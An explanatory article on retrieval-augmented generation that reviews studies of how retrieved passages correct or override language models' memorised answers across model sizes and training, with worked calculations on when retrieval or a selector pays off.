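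*Memory vs. Context?* better tests whether the trend comes from knowledge alone, because almost all of its models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew most capital cities. The prompt gave a false capital in one sentence and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to keep the right answer more often in the Pythia family (a rank correlation of 0.82 with size) and among Qwen3 base models (0.90). The correlation was only 0.14 among Qwen3 models with further training.

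*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a slight trend in the other direction. The researchers gave models worked examples based on a pseudoscientific rule, then asked a question that called for the true answer. Among answers that matched either the truth or the false rule, the share that matched the truth fell from 27.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model to 24.1% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Over the same range, scores on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 45% to 72%. Models that are better at picking up patterns may therefore be more likely to apply false ones.

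Most leading models also did poorly, though they surely know much of the textbook science that the rules contradict. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the truth 55% of the time, Kimi K3 45% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. Worked examples influence models differently from retrieved documents, so these figures aren't estimates of loss rates in retrieval. But the gap between different developers' models is over ten times the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 base models.

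### How instruction training changes the balance

Instruction training turns a base model into an assistant by training it on requests and good replies. It can change how much the model relies on its prompt without changing the model's size or most of its knowledge.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-trained versions. They stated each false claim either in a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or in a coherent passage that also described Messi's career in the NBA. The table shows how often the models followed the false claim before and after instruction training.

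| Model | Single sentence | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Instruction training made all three models much less likely to accept a bare assertion, but hardly less likely to accept a passage with supporting detail, which is closer to what retrieval usually returns. If the models lost answers they knew at these rates, the trained Llama model would have to know 2.6 times as many answers as the base model before it lost more of them to single sentences. With coherent passages, it would have to know only 3% more.

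Pandere and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. Before and after training, mostly the same heads determined whether a model relied on the prompt or its memory. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt cut the base Gemma model's rate of following single false sentences by 83 percentage points. Training seems to have adjusted the strength of existing components, which would explain how it can change a model's behaviour so much without adding parameters or facts.

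The direction of the change depends on the training, as *Memory vs. Context?* showed with opposite shifts on book authors. Averaged over all six kinds of fact, the rate of memorised answers rose by 21 points in the instruction-trained Ministral 3 models, but fell by 5 points in the versions trained for reasoning and by 13 in Qwen3.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that models' reliance on the prompt rose early in instruction training and then fell. Scores on standard benchmarks kept improving throughout, so a developer who watched only those would miss the change. They trace the fall to training examples whose context only repeats what the model already knows, so the model can learn to answer without using the context.

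Developers can also train for either behaviour. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to T5's training data, the memorisation ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. This helps when a system's documents are more reliable than its memory, but it is dangerous if someone plants false documents. Li and colleagues instead mixed examples in which the demonstrated rule applied with examples in which it didn't. Across four models, accuracy on the true answers rose by an average of 9%, and the models also got better at following valid examples.

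The wording of the prompt can matter as much as any of these factors. In *Memory vs. Context?*, the instruction-trained Qwen3-14B never gave the correct capital after a false statement when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer format, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. Telling a model what to trust works less well. In *Task Matters* (2025), models that were supposed to answer from their own knowledge did worse when a passage contradicted it, and worse still when the passage was more plausible.

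## How the overall gain from retrieval changes with model size

Whether retrieval is worth using depends on the errors it corrects as well as the answers it loses. The net benefit, $(1-a)g - ad$, is equal to

$$g - a(g+d)$$

If the correction rate $g$ is 50% and the loss rate $d$ is 12% at every model size, each extra percentage point of closed-book accuracy $a$ lowers the gain from retrieval by 0.62 points. Of this drop, 0.50 points come from having fewer errors to fix and 0.12 from having more correct answers to lose.

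So the gain from retrieval should shrink with model size even if larger models hardly ever lose an answer they got right without it. A gain that shrinks but stays positive is therefore little evidence of lost answers. A fall in accuracy when retrieval is added is much better evidence, since the share of answers lost must be at least as large as the fall.

### Early comparisons of small and large models

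Researchers had noticed that the gain shrinks with model size before Cao and colleagues wrote about inverse scaling. In *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Retrieval helped the 7-billion-parameter model most and narrowed the performance gap between the three. They attributed this to smaller models knowing less and so having more to gain.

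The scores for this comparison appear only in a chart, but exact figures are available for five models, including the smallest Llama 2, on 500 items from Natural Questions. Each model answered without documents, with the top ten passages from dense retrieval, and with ten highly ranked passages chosen because they did not contain the answer.

| Model | No documents | Retrieved passages | Related passages without the answer |
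|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11.2% | 35.2% | 5.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 16.6% | 33.4% | 9.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | 27.2% | 39.0% | 10.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.4% | 39.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 43.6% | 21.6% |

Ordinary retrieval raised Llama 2's accuracy by 16.8 points and GPT-4's by 9.0. Llama 2's gain equals 20% of its original errors. The same share of GPT-4's errors would have been 13.2 points, so GPT-4 having fewer errors to fix explains a bit less than half of the difference between the two gains. GPT-4 must also have corrected a smaller share of its errors than Llama 2 or changed more correct answers to wrong ones, but the net scores don't show which.

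The last column is more informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-003 (an older OpenAI model) each fell by about 17 points, so they lost correct answers to at least 17% of the questions. Llama 2 7B couldn't have lost that many, because it answered only 16.6% correctly to begin with. GPT-4 lost correct answers to at least 13.0% of the questions, which is more than Mistral 7B initially answered correctly. Yet as a share of its initial correct answers, GPT-4's drop was the smallest of the five, at 38%. This matches the pattern in the higher-baseline argument. However, the passages were deliberately bad, the OpenAI models were given a slightly different prompt, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the sizes of its two newer models.

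In a larger test, Ren and colleagues found that retrieval could help a model on one dataset and hurt it on another. Dense retrieval raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on Natural Questions from 30.9% to 35.8% but lowered it on TriviaQA from 74.8% to 69.8%. The top ten passages contained the answer more often on TriviaQA (89% of the time) than on Natural Questions (80%), so poor search results can't explain the loss.

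The baseline can explain the 9.8-point difference between the two gains, because a correction rate of about 12% and a loss rate of about 11% on both datasets would produce both results. At those rates, a little over half of the difference would come from having fewer errors to fix, and the rest from having more correct answers to lose. The true rates may well have differed between the datasets, but the model did go from right to wrong on at least 4.9% of the TriviaQA questions.

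### When the passage overrides memory

Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, tested ten models, ranging from a 60-million-parameter Flan-T5 to GPT-4. They wrote 14,837 questions from facts in Wikipedia and gave each model only the top-ranked passage. Retrieval raised the accuracy of small and medium-sized models by up to 49.2%. Llama 2 and the GPT models gained less and sometimes lost accuracy.

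The choice of questions contributed to this result. PopQA consists mostly of questions about obscure subjects, whereas Maekawa and colleagues deliberately included many well-known facts. When both the subject and the fact about it were common in Wikipedia, the GPT models answered over 80% of questions correctly from memory. Retrieval lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on popular questions and raised it on rare ones.

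One popular question was which university George H. W. Bush attended. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "Yale University" from memory. BM25 then returned a passage about his presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, and the model changed its answer to Texas A&M.

GPT-3.5 seems to have relied on the passage most of the time. With the four kinds of retriever, whether its answer was right matched whether the passage contained the answer for 82% to 89% of questions. In the extreme case where the two always match, accuracy with retrieval is simply $c$, the share of passages that contain the answer. The net benefit is then

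$$c - a$$

When a model answers only from the retrieved passages, higher closed-book accuracy does not improve its accuracy with retrieval. If 60% of passages contain the answer, retrieval adds 40 points for a model with 20% closed-book accuracy and subtracts 20 points for a model with 80%.

Some of the reliance on retrieved passages came from the prompt, which told the models to answer the question "given a context" and didn't mention their own knowledge. GPT models often replied that the context did not provide the information, and Llama models sometimes did too. The scoring counted these replies as wrong, even if the model had answered correctly without a passage. The losses are real, but a prompt that allowed answers from memory would probably have prevented some of them.

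Every model, including the largest, improved when given a passage that supported the correct answer. The losses therefore came from retrieval errors. The same errors affected small models, but these models answered fewer questions correctly without retrieval, so they had fewer correct answers to lose.

### A recent test on fusion science

*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between two much newer models. Experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote 250 questions on inertial confinement fusion, in which a laser or other driver compresses a capsule of fuel until it fuses. Each model answered every question three times, and three language models scored the answers, with partial credit. One of these judges, GPT-5.4, was also one of the two models in the retrieval test. Two research agents, URSA and Open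 Deep Research, supplied evidence from the literature in place of a simple retriever.

| Model | No documents | URSA | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

GPT-5.4's gains of 0.7 and 1.3 points were not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that it had less room to improve, 36.8 points compared with Gemma 4's 65.3. But Gemma 4 gained 21% to 23% of the points it was missing, and at that rate GPT-5.4 would have gained about 8. The difference between the two agents' scores for Gemma 4 has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. If the margin for GPT-5.4 is similar, its true gain could be 5 points but is unlikely to be 8.

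Documents may not be able to fix GPT-5.4's remaining errors. About a quarter of the questions require a numerical calculation, and GPT-5.4 scored lowest on these. A paper may supply the right formula, but the model still has to choose the right physical assumptions and do the arithmetic. It's also possible that retrieval corrected some answers and made about as many others wrong. Radha and colleagues report only average scores, which fit either explanation.

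### Training models from scratch

Most of these comparisons mix the effect of size with differences in training. To avoid this, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained their own models with one architecture at six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave the models five passages per question from collections of up to 20 billion tokens. These collections came from the same source as the training text but were not used in training.

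The main measure was perplexity, for which lower is better. It is one divided by the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to each token of the correct answer. If the answer is a single token, a probability of 5% gives a perplexity of 20, and a probability of 50% gives a perplexity of 2.

Singh and colleagues fitted the results with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of data:

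$$L = A n^{-\alpha} + B t^{-\beta} + L_0 - C n^{-\delta} s^{-\zeta} \log(1 + \eta r)$$

Here $L$ is perplexity, and the researchers fitted the other constants separately for each test. The terms work as follows:

- $A n^{-\alpha}$ is the part of perplexity that falls as the number of parameters, $n$ (in billions), increases. On Natural Questions $\alpha$ is 0.391, so a tenfold increase in parameters reduces this term by 59%.
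- $B t^{-\beta}$ does the same for the number of training tokens, $t$, also in billions.
- $L_0$ is the perplexity that would remain with unlimited parameters and training data, but no retrieval.
- The last term is the improvement from retrieval. It grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, $r$ (in billions of tokens), so each doubling adds about the same amount. The constant $\eta$ sets how soon the gains begin.

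The factors $n^{-\delta}$ and $s^{-\zeta}$, where $s$ is the number of training tokens per parameter, let the benefit of retrieval vary between models. A positive $\delta$ means that retrieval helps larger models less, and a positive $\zeta$ means that it helps models less if they were trained on more tokens per parameter. The paper's first version, from April 2026, left out both factors and so assumed that retrieval lowered every model's perplexity by the same amount. Adding them in the revision cut the average prediction error on held-out results from 7.0% to 6.3%.

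The fitted $\delta$ was positive on seven of nine tests. On Natural Questions it was 0.604, so with the same number of training tokens per parameter, a model ten times as large gained a quarter as much from retrieval.

Perplexity exaggerates this trend somewhat. Doubling the probability of a one-token answer from 5% to 10% lowers perplexity by 10, but doubling it from 25% to 50% lowers it by only 2. Small models start with high perplexity, so the same proportional improvement lowers it by more. This explains only part of the trend on Natural Questions, where a tenfold increase in size and training data cuts the gain from retrieval by a factor of 4 but the rest of the reducible perplexity by only about 2.5. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two fall at roughly the same rate.

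### Why accuracy went the other way

When Singh and colleagues fitted the same formula to error rates instead of perplexity, the trend reversed. On all six multiple-choice tests with stable results, retrieval improved accuracy more in larger models and in models with more training per parameter.

Both trends can hold because a multiple-choice answer depends on which option the model finds most likely, and not just on the probability of the correct one. Here is an invented example with one-token answers:

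| | Small model, without → with retrieval | Large model, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 1% → 3% | 20% → 30% |
| Probability of the best wrong option | 4% → 6% | 25% → 25% |
| Perplexity of the correct option | 100 → 33 | 5 → 3.3 |
| Model's choice | Wrong → wrong | Wrong → right |

The small model's perplexity falls by 67 and the large model's by less than 2, but only the large model's answer changes. A passage on the right topic can make every related option more likely. To choose correctly, the model also has to work out which option the passage supports, and larger models seem to be better at this.

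An intermediate measure supports this explanation. The researchers also scored the probability of the correct option relative to the other options, regardless of which one the model chose. On five of the six tests, the trend with model size went in the same direction as it did for accuracy. The reversal therefore comes mainly from comparing the options, not from scoring the final choice as simply right or wrong.

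The models behind these accuracy results may be too small to show the effect of a higher baseline, so the results are not strong evidence against a shrinking gain. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, exact-match accuracy hardly varied, presumably because the models got almost everything wrong. When $a$ is close to zero, the net benefit is close to $g$, so any change in the net benefit with model size mostly reflects how well the models use the passages.

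The gain could therefore rise with model size at first and then fall. Suppose the loss rate is always 10%. A tiny model that knows 2% of the answers and corrects 5% of its errors gains 4.7 points. A medium-sized one that knows 30% and corrects 40% gains 25 points. A large one that knows 80% and also corrects 40% gains nothing. The smallest models don't always gain the least, because training matters too. The 60-million-parameter Flan-T5 had been trained to follow instructions and answer questions, and it reached 78.1% accuracy in Maekawa and colleagues' test when the passage supported the answer. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, by contrast, retrieval lowered accuracy even in models with several billion parameters.

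### Text the model has already seen

Singh and colleagues also let models retrieve from their own training data. For the models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, this produced 72% to 92% of the improvement from retrieving unseen text, which suggests that the models had not fully absorbed their training data. The extra benefit of unseen text was largest in models with little training and mostly disappeared as training increased.

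A model that has seen a fact in training may therefore still be unable to recall it when asked. It may not have seen the fact often enough to store it, or it may have stored the fact too weakly to recall it from a plain question, in which case a passage can serve as a reminder. Because the improvement was measured in perplexity, some of it may come just from seeing related vocabulary.

This doesn't weaken the higher-baseline argument, because $a$ counts only the answers a model gets right without documents. But it means that the amount of text a model was trained on is a poor predictor of how much it can gain from retrieval.

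### Fewer errors to fix or more answers to lose?

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) also retrieved from training data, but they used models trained with much more computation. Their smallest training run used about four times as much as the largest in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They tested five models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The last column below shows the gain divided by the model's error rate without retrieval.

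| Training computation (smallest = 1) | No documents | With retrieval | Gain | Errors removed (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 11.9 points | 23.2% |
| 3.4 | 60.2% | 69.4% | 9.2 points | 23.2% |
| 12 | 66.2% | 74.1% | 7.9 points | 23.3% |
| 31 | 71.1% | 77.8% | 6.7 points | 23.1% |
| 130 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 5.5 points | 23.4% |

The gain fell by more than half, but retrieval removed almost the same share of errors every time. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies for the most straightforward explanation, which is that the larger models gained less because they had fewer errors left. The larger models may even have used the passages slightly better. Fang and colleagues take 94.1% as the highest achievable score on MMLU, and retrieval closed 26% of the gap to that score for the smallest model and 31% for the largest.

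Lost answers could still be part of the picture. The net share of errors removed is

$$g - d\,\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The fraction $a/(1-a)$ rises from 0.95 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the largest. With a constant loss rate of 5%, the correction rate would have to rise from 28% to 39% to keep the net share at 23%. That is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence for the two increases to offset each other so exactly at all five sizes. Retrieval changed 28.1% of a 6.4-billion-parameter model's answers. Since the net gain was at least 5.5 points, retrieval can have turned correct answers into wrong ones on at most about 11% of questions, and probably fewer, because some changes would have been from one wrong answer to another.

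Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, measured the correction rate directly. They tested Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on Natural Questions and looked only at the questions each model got wrong without documents. With a collection of about 22 million web pages, retrieval corrected between 16.2% and 20.6% of each model's errors. The rate was fairly stable over a 23-fold range of sizes, even though the larger models' remaining errors were probably on harder questions. If retrieval corrects 18% of errors, it corrects the answers to 16.2% of all questions for a model that knows 10% of the answers, and 12.6% for a model that knows 30%.

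Ning and colleagues also report that the medium-sized models made the best use of passages containing the answer, and that the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, did less well. This comparison probably understates how well the largest model used them. It divides each model's correction rate by how often the passages contained the answer across all questions, but such passages were likely easier to find for the questions that the smaller models got wrong and the largest got right. A fairer denominator would cover the same questions as the correction rate.

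The mental health test by Gupta and colleagues partly fits the same explanation. GPT-4.1 nano was the only model whose recall improved significantly with retrieval in all seven risk categories. The larger models' significant improvements were mostly in categories where they had done worse without retrieval.

None of these results shows that larger models lose more answers. The evidence for that comes from falls in accuracy, such as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA, some larger models in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, and the largest Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL models tested by Anugraha and colleagues. But a fall proves only that the larger model lost some answers. The smaller model may have lost just as many and made up for them with corrections. The test with related passages that lacked the answer gives stronger evidence, because some of the smaller models had too few correct answers to lose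 as many as the larger ones did.

The Llama 2 ranking and the fusion test can't distinguish between the two explanations because both report only net changes. The perplexity results can't either, because perplexity doesn't classify answers as right or wrong.

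## Deciding when a knowledgeable model should use retrieval

In the first version of the experiments by Cao and colleagues, Mistral-Large answered more questions correctly from memory than OpenAI's o3-mini did. When given documents, it did worse than o3-mini and worse than it had from memory. If it had kept every answer it already had right, it would have stayed ahead of o3-mini. Preserving known answers could therefore improve accuracy a lot. Researchers have tried to do this by changing the prompt, using retrieval for only some questions, and training the model.

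### Showing the model its own draft

With a prompting method called OwnKnow, the model first answers without documents. Software then puts this draft and the documents into a second prompt, which tells the model it can revise the draft. The extra step adds little computation, because the first prompt contains no documents and the draft is short.

OwnKnow consistently raised retrieval robustness in the first version of the study. S2A, which had the model pick out the relevant documents before answering, didn't help. Cao and colleagues suspect that the irrelevant passages in real search results are harder to spot than the artificial ones in earlier tests of S2A.

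OwnKnow made models more robust but tended to lower their best accuracy across the different numbers of documents. The 2026 revision found the same trade-off in newer models, with the best accuracy falling for all of them except the Claude models.

Cao and colleagues think the draft acts as an anchor. A model that sticks to its draft loses fewer correct answers but also corrects fewer wrong ones, and the no-degradation rate (NDR) measures only the losses. NDR also uses the draft as its baseline, so a model that always repeated its draft would get a perfect NDR and gain nothing from retrieval.

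Whether an anchor raises accuracy depends partly on how much the model knows. The large model in the invented example has a closed-book accuracy of 60%, a loss rate of 12% and a correction rate of 50%. If the draft halved its loss rate, the model would keep 3.6 more correct answers per 100 questions, so accuracy would rise as long as the correction rate stayed above 41%. Halving the small model's loss rate would keep 3 more correct answers per 100, but accuracy would fall if the correction rate dropped below about 46%. The small model has more errors to fix, so it loses more correct answers for each point its correction rate drops.

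### Using retrieval for only some questions

A selector is a program that chooses, for each question, between the answer with retrieval and the one without. Dado and colleagues built several by training predictors on 24,000 questions from each of three datasets to estimate how much retrieval would improve an answer.

Simple statistics about the question, such as how rare its words are, were almost useless as predictors. The trained predictors all needed more information, and each had its own cost:

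- **Bert-Ret** reads the question and the top five passages. It needs no extra answers from the language model, but the search has to run every time.
- **Bert-Gen-2A** also reads both answers. Its predictions were the most accurate, but the language model has to answer every question twice.
- **Internal Prober** reads the language model's internal activity instead of its finished answers. This cuts the number of generated tokens by 82% to 95% compared with writing out both answers, but it can't work with closed models, whose internals outsiders can't access.

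The table shows results for Falcon3-10B with BM25 on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. Another language model graded the answers, and the scores are average grades from 0 to 1, not shares of correct answers. Dado and colleagues trained each selector on three measures of answer quality, and the table gives each selector's best result.

| Strategy | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Never use retrieval | 0.380 |
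| Always use retrieval | 0.477 |
| Bert-Ret | 0.495 |
| Bert-Gen-2A | 0.496 |
| Internal Prober | 0.501 |
| Perfect selector | 0.558 |

The best selector improved on always using retrieval by 0.024, about 30% of the gain a perfect selector would have achieved. This share was 32% on TriviaQA but only 13% on HotpotQA.

How often a selector chooses the better answer is a poor measure of its value. One version of Bert-Gen-2A chose correctly on 57.9% of the NQ-Open questions, slightly less often than a system that always used retrieval (58.6%), but its average grade was higher (0.492 against 0.477). Its mistakes must have been mostly on questions where the two answers were about equally good.

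The choice of baseline can also make a selector look better than it is. On another quality measure, always using retrieval lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score on NQ-Open from 0.439 to 0.329, while using Internal Prober to decide when to retrieve gave a score of 0.455. Dado and colleagues report that Internal Prober closed 60% of the gap between always using retrieval and perfect selection. But never using retrieval would have closed 53% of that gap.

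Selectors helped less with dense retrieval, probably because it returned fewer bad passages to avoid. For Falcon3-10B on NQ-Open, none of the three selectors did better than always using retrieval on the same measure.

The perfect selector's score may be impossible to reach, a point *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) makes about systems that choose between several language models. A perfect selector's lead proves that correct answers are available, but not that any rule can identify them in advance. Some of the lead is also luck, since a perfect selector benefits whenever one of two answers is right by chance. The failure of a few selectors, however, doesn't prove that a better one is impossible.

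### Letting the model decide whether to search

The language model can also make the choice itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Self-RAG, a 2023 system that trains a model to output a special marker when its draft is uncertain. The marker triggers a search, and the model uses the results in its next step. Unlike the selectors above, this approach avoids unnecessary searches.

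Current models can do something similar without special training. In the revision by Cao and colleagues, a set-up called AutoTool let each model use a retriever at most once per question. GPT-5 searched in 33% of cases and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in 87%. The Claude and Gemini models searched in over 99%, so for them AutoTool was hardly different from always using retrieval.

Robustness still fell for the GPT and Qwen models. This is odd, because a model that doesn't search should usually give the same answer as it does without retrieval. The cause isn't known. Inconsistency between runs may partly explain the drop for GPT-5. If a model searches in one run but not the next, its answers will vary between set-ups for reasons unrelated to the documents. A model may also search on the wrong questions, or write a search query that is worse than the original question.

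Results on reasoning tasks are more encouraging. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding retrieved text by default often lowered performance on maths problems. Letting the model decide when to search raised scores by 1.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and by 6.4 points on the harder MATH-500. The model searched more often on harder problems, as expected if it can recognise when it needs retrieval.

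Timing also matters when a model reasons through many steps. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) found that uncertainty about a person, place or other named thing was a good signal to search, particularly for names that appeared in fewer than 100 documents. Among the failures it analysed, 31% involved retrieved text that arrived while the model was still exploring how to solve the problem, and 18% involved text that contradicted sound reasoning. The second kind is close to a lost answer, since the model was reasoning soundly before it saw the text.

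### Training models to withstand poor documents

*Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* fine-tuned (further trained) open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on questions paired with documents. When every training document contained the answer, the models became easier to distract on the easier datasets. When half were distractors, the models still used good documents just as well, and on three of five datasets they did almost as well with a distracting document as with none. A distracting document can correct few errors, so the models must have lost few of the answers they knew on those three. Questions that required several documents or a long conversation remained a problem.

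The same study offers some support for the higher-baseline argument. Before fine-tuning, distractors did little harm on questions about Amazon products, which the models knew almost nothing about. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more vulnerable than the open models, especially on general knowledge and school science.

This kind of training requires suitable questions and documents, and access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service. More elaborate versions may not be worth the effort for newer models. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of choosing the training documents, as well as methods that penalise a model for doing much worse with some documents than with others. On TriviaQA, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of four ways of choosing documents was 7.4 points for Llama 2 7B (a relative difference of 14.65%) and 2.5 points for Llama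 3 8B (4.36%).

For Llama 2, one of the penalty methods, IRM, gave the best average accuracy over four datasets, 46.7%. For Llama 3, IRM reached 46.9%, while simply training on the top search result reached 49.2%. Llama 3 averaged 34.8% without any training, so training still helped, although part of the gain probably came from learning to give short answers that exactly matched the references.

The two Llama models are almost the same size, so the comparison suggesting that more capable models need less robustness training is between an older model and a newer one. It need not conflict with larger models having a lower NDR. Differences in size had less effect. Among Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions, the gap between the four ways of choosing documents fell from 3.1 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.0 at 1.5 billion, then stayed between 0.7 and 1.1 up to 72 billion.

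Ding and colleagues also measured accuracy only with documents, so their results can't show how many known answers the models lost. Suppose that one training method gives the invented large model a loss rate of 12% and a correction rate of 50%, and another gives it 6% and 41%. Accuracy with retrieval is 72.8% either way, but NDR is 92.8% with the first method and 96.4% with the second.

### A worked decision

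A developer can largely decide when to use retrieval by testing the model on a sample of real questions, with and without retrieval. Suppose the sample has 400 questions and the model answers 280 correctly from memory, so $a$ is 70%. With retrieval, it gets 42 of those 280 wrong and 36 of the other 120 right, so $d$ is 15% and $g$ is 30%.

Always using retrieval would give 274 correct answers instead of 280, lowering accuracy from 70% to 68.5%. The model's accuracy without retrieval is just above the break-even accuracy, $g/(g+d)$, of 66.7%. But the sample is too small to be sure of the fall, which has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. A 1.5-point fall would be statistically significant only with more than eight times as many questions. The developer might then leave retrieval off on cost grounds alone.

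In the 200-question pilot for *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, every model did best with no retrieval. BM25 retrieval cut the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 19.5% to 5.5%.

The developer may also care more about errors that retrieval introduces than about errors the model makes without it. For the hypothetical large model, retrieval corrects 20 wrong answers per 100 questions and makes 7.2 correct answers wrong. Always using retrieval is worthwhile unless losing a correct answer is at least 2.8 times as bad as leaving a wrong one uncorrected, which might be the case in a medical setting.

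A selector that decides when to use retrieval could do better than always or never retrieving. In the 400-question sample, a perfect selector would get 316 answers right, or 79%. Its choices affect accuracy on only 78 questions, the 42 that retrieval made wrong and the 36 that it corrected. On the rest, the answers with and without retrieval are either both right or both wrong.

Let $r$ be the share of those 78 questions on which a selector chooses correctly, and suppose that it does equally well on both kinds. Compared with never using retrieval, it changes accuracy by

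$$(1-a)g\,r - ad\,(1-r)$$

This is positive when $r$ is greater than $ad/[ad+(1-a)g]$. Compared with always using retrieval, the selector saves $ad\,r$ and gives up $(1-a)g(1-r)$, so it comes out ahead when $r$ is greater than $(1-a)g/[ad+(1-a)g]$. To be worth having, it must beat the better of the two fixed policies:

$$r > \frac{\max\{ad,\ (1-a)g\}}{ad+(1-a)g}$$

For the sample, that is 42 out of 78, or 54%. The table compares this with the earlier invented models.

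| Model | Lost share | Corrected share | Better fixed policy | Selector must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, $a$ = 30% | 6.0% | 35.0% | Always | 85% |
| Large, $a$ = 60% | 7.2% | 20.0% | Always | 74% |
| Sample, $a$ = 70% | 10.5% | 9.0% | Never | 54% |
| Large, if $a$ = 90% | 10.8% | 5.0% | Never | 68% |

A selector is easiest to justify when retrieval introduces about as many errors as it corrects. For a model that knows little, always using retrieval is hard to beat. Passing the threshold isn't enough in practice, because the selector adds overhead. In the sample, $r$ would have to be 69% for the selector to gain 3 points over never using retrieval. Some of the 78 changes will also be due to chance, and on those no selector can be expected to choose correctly more than half the time.

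It may not take a trained predictor to reach that level. Suppose half of the 400 questions are about well-known subjects and half about obscure ones:

| | Well-known | Obscure |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 190 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Lost with retrieval | 30 | 12 |
| Corrected with retrieval | 2 | 34 |
| Net change | −28 | +22 |

Using retrieval only for the obscure subjects would give 302 correct answers, or 75.5%, which is 5.5 points better than never using it and 7 points better than always using it. Mallen and colleagues tried the same idea in 2022 with their popularity rule. The developer should check any such rule on questions that weren't used to choose it, and check it again after changing the model or the retriever, since either change can alter all three rates.
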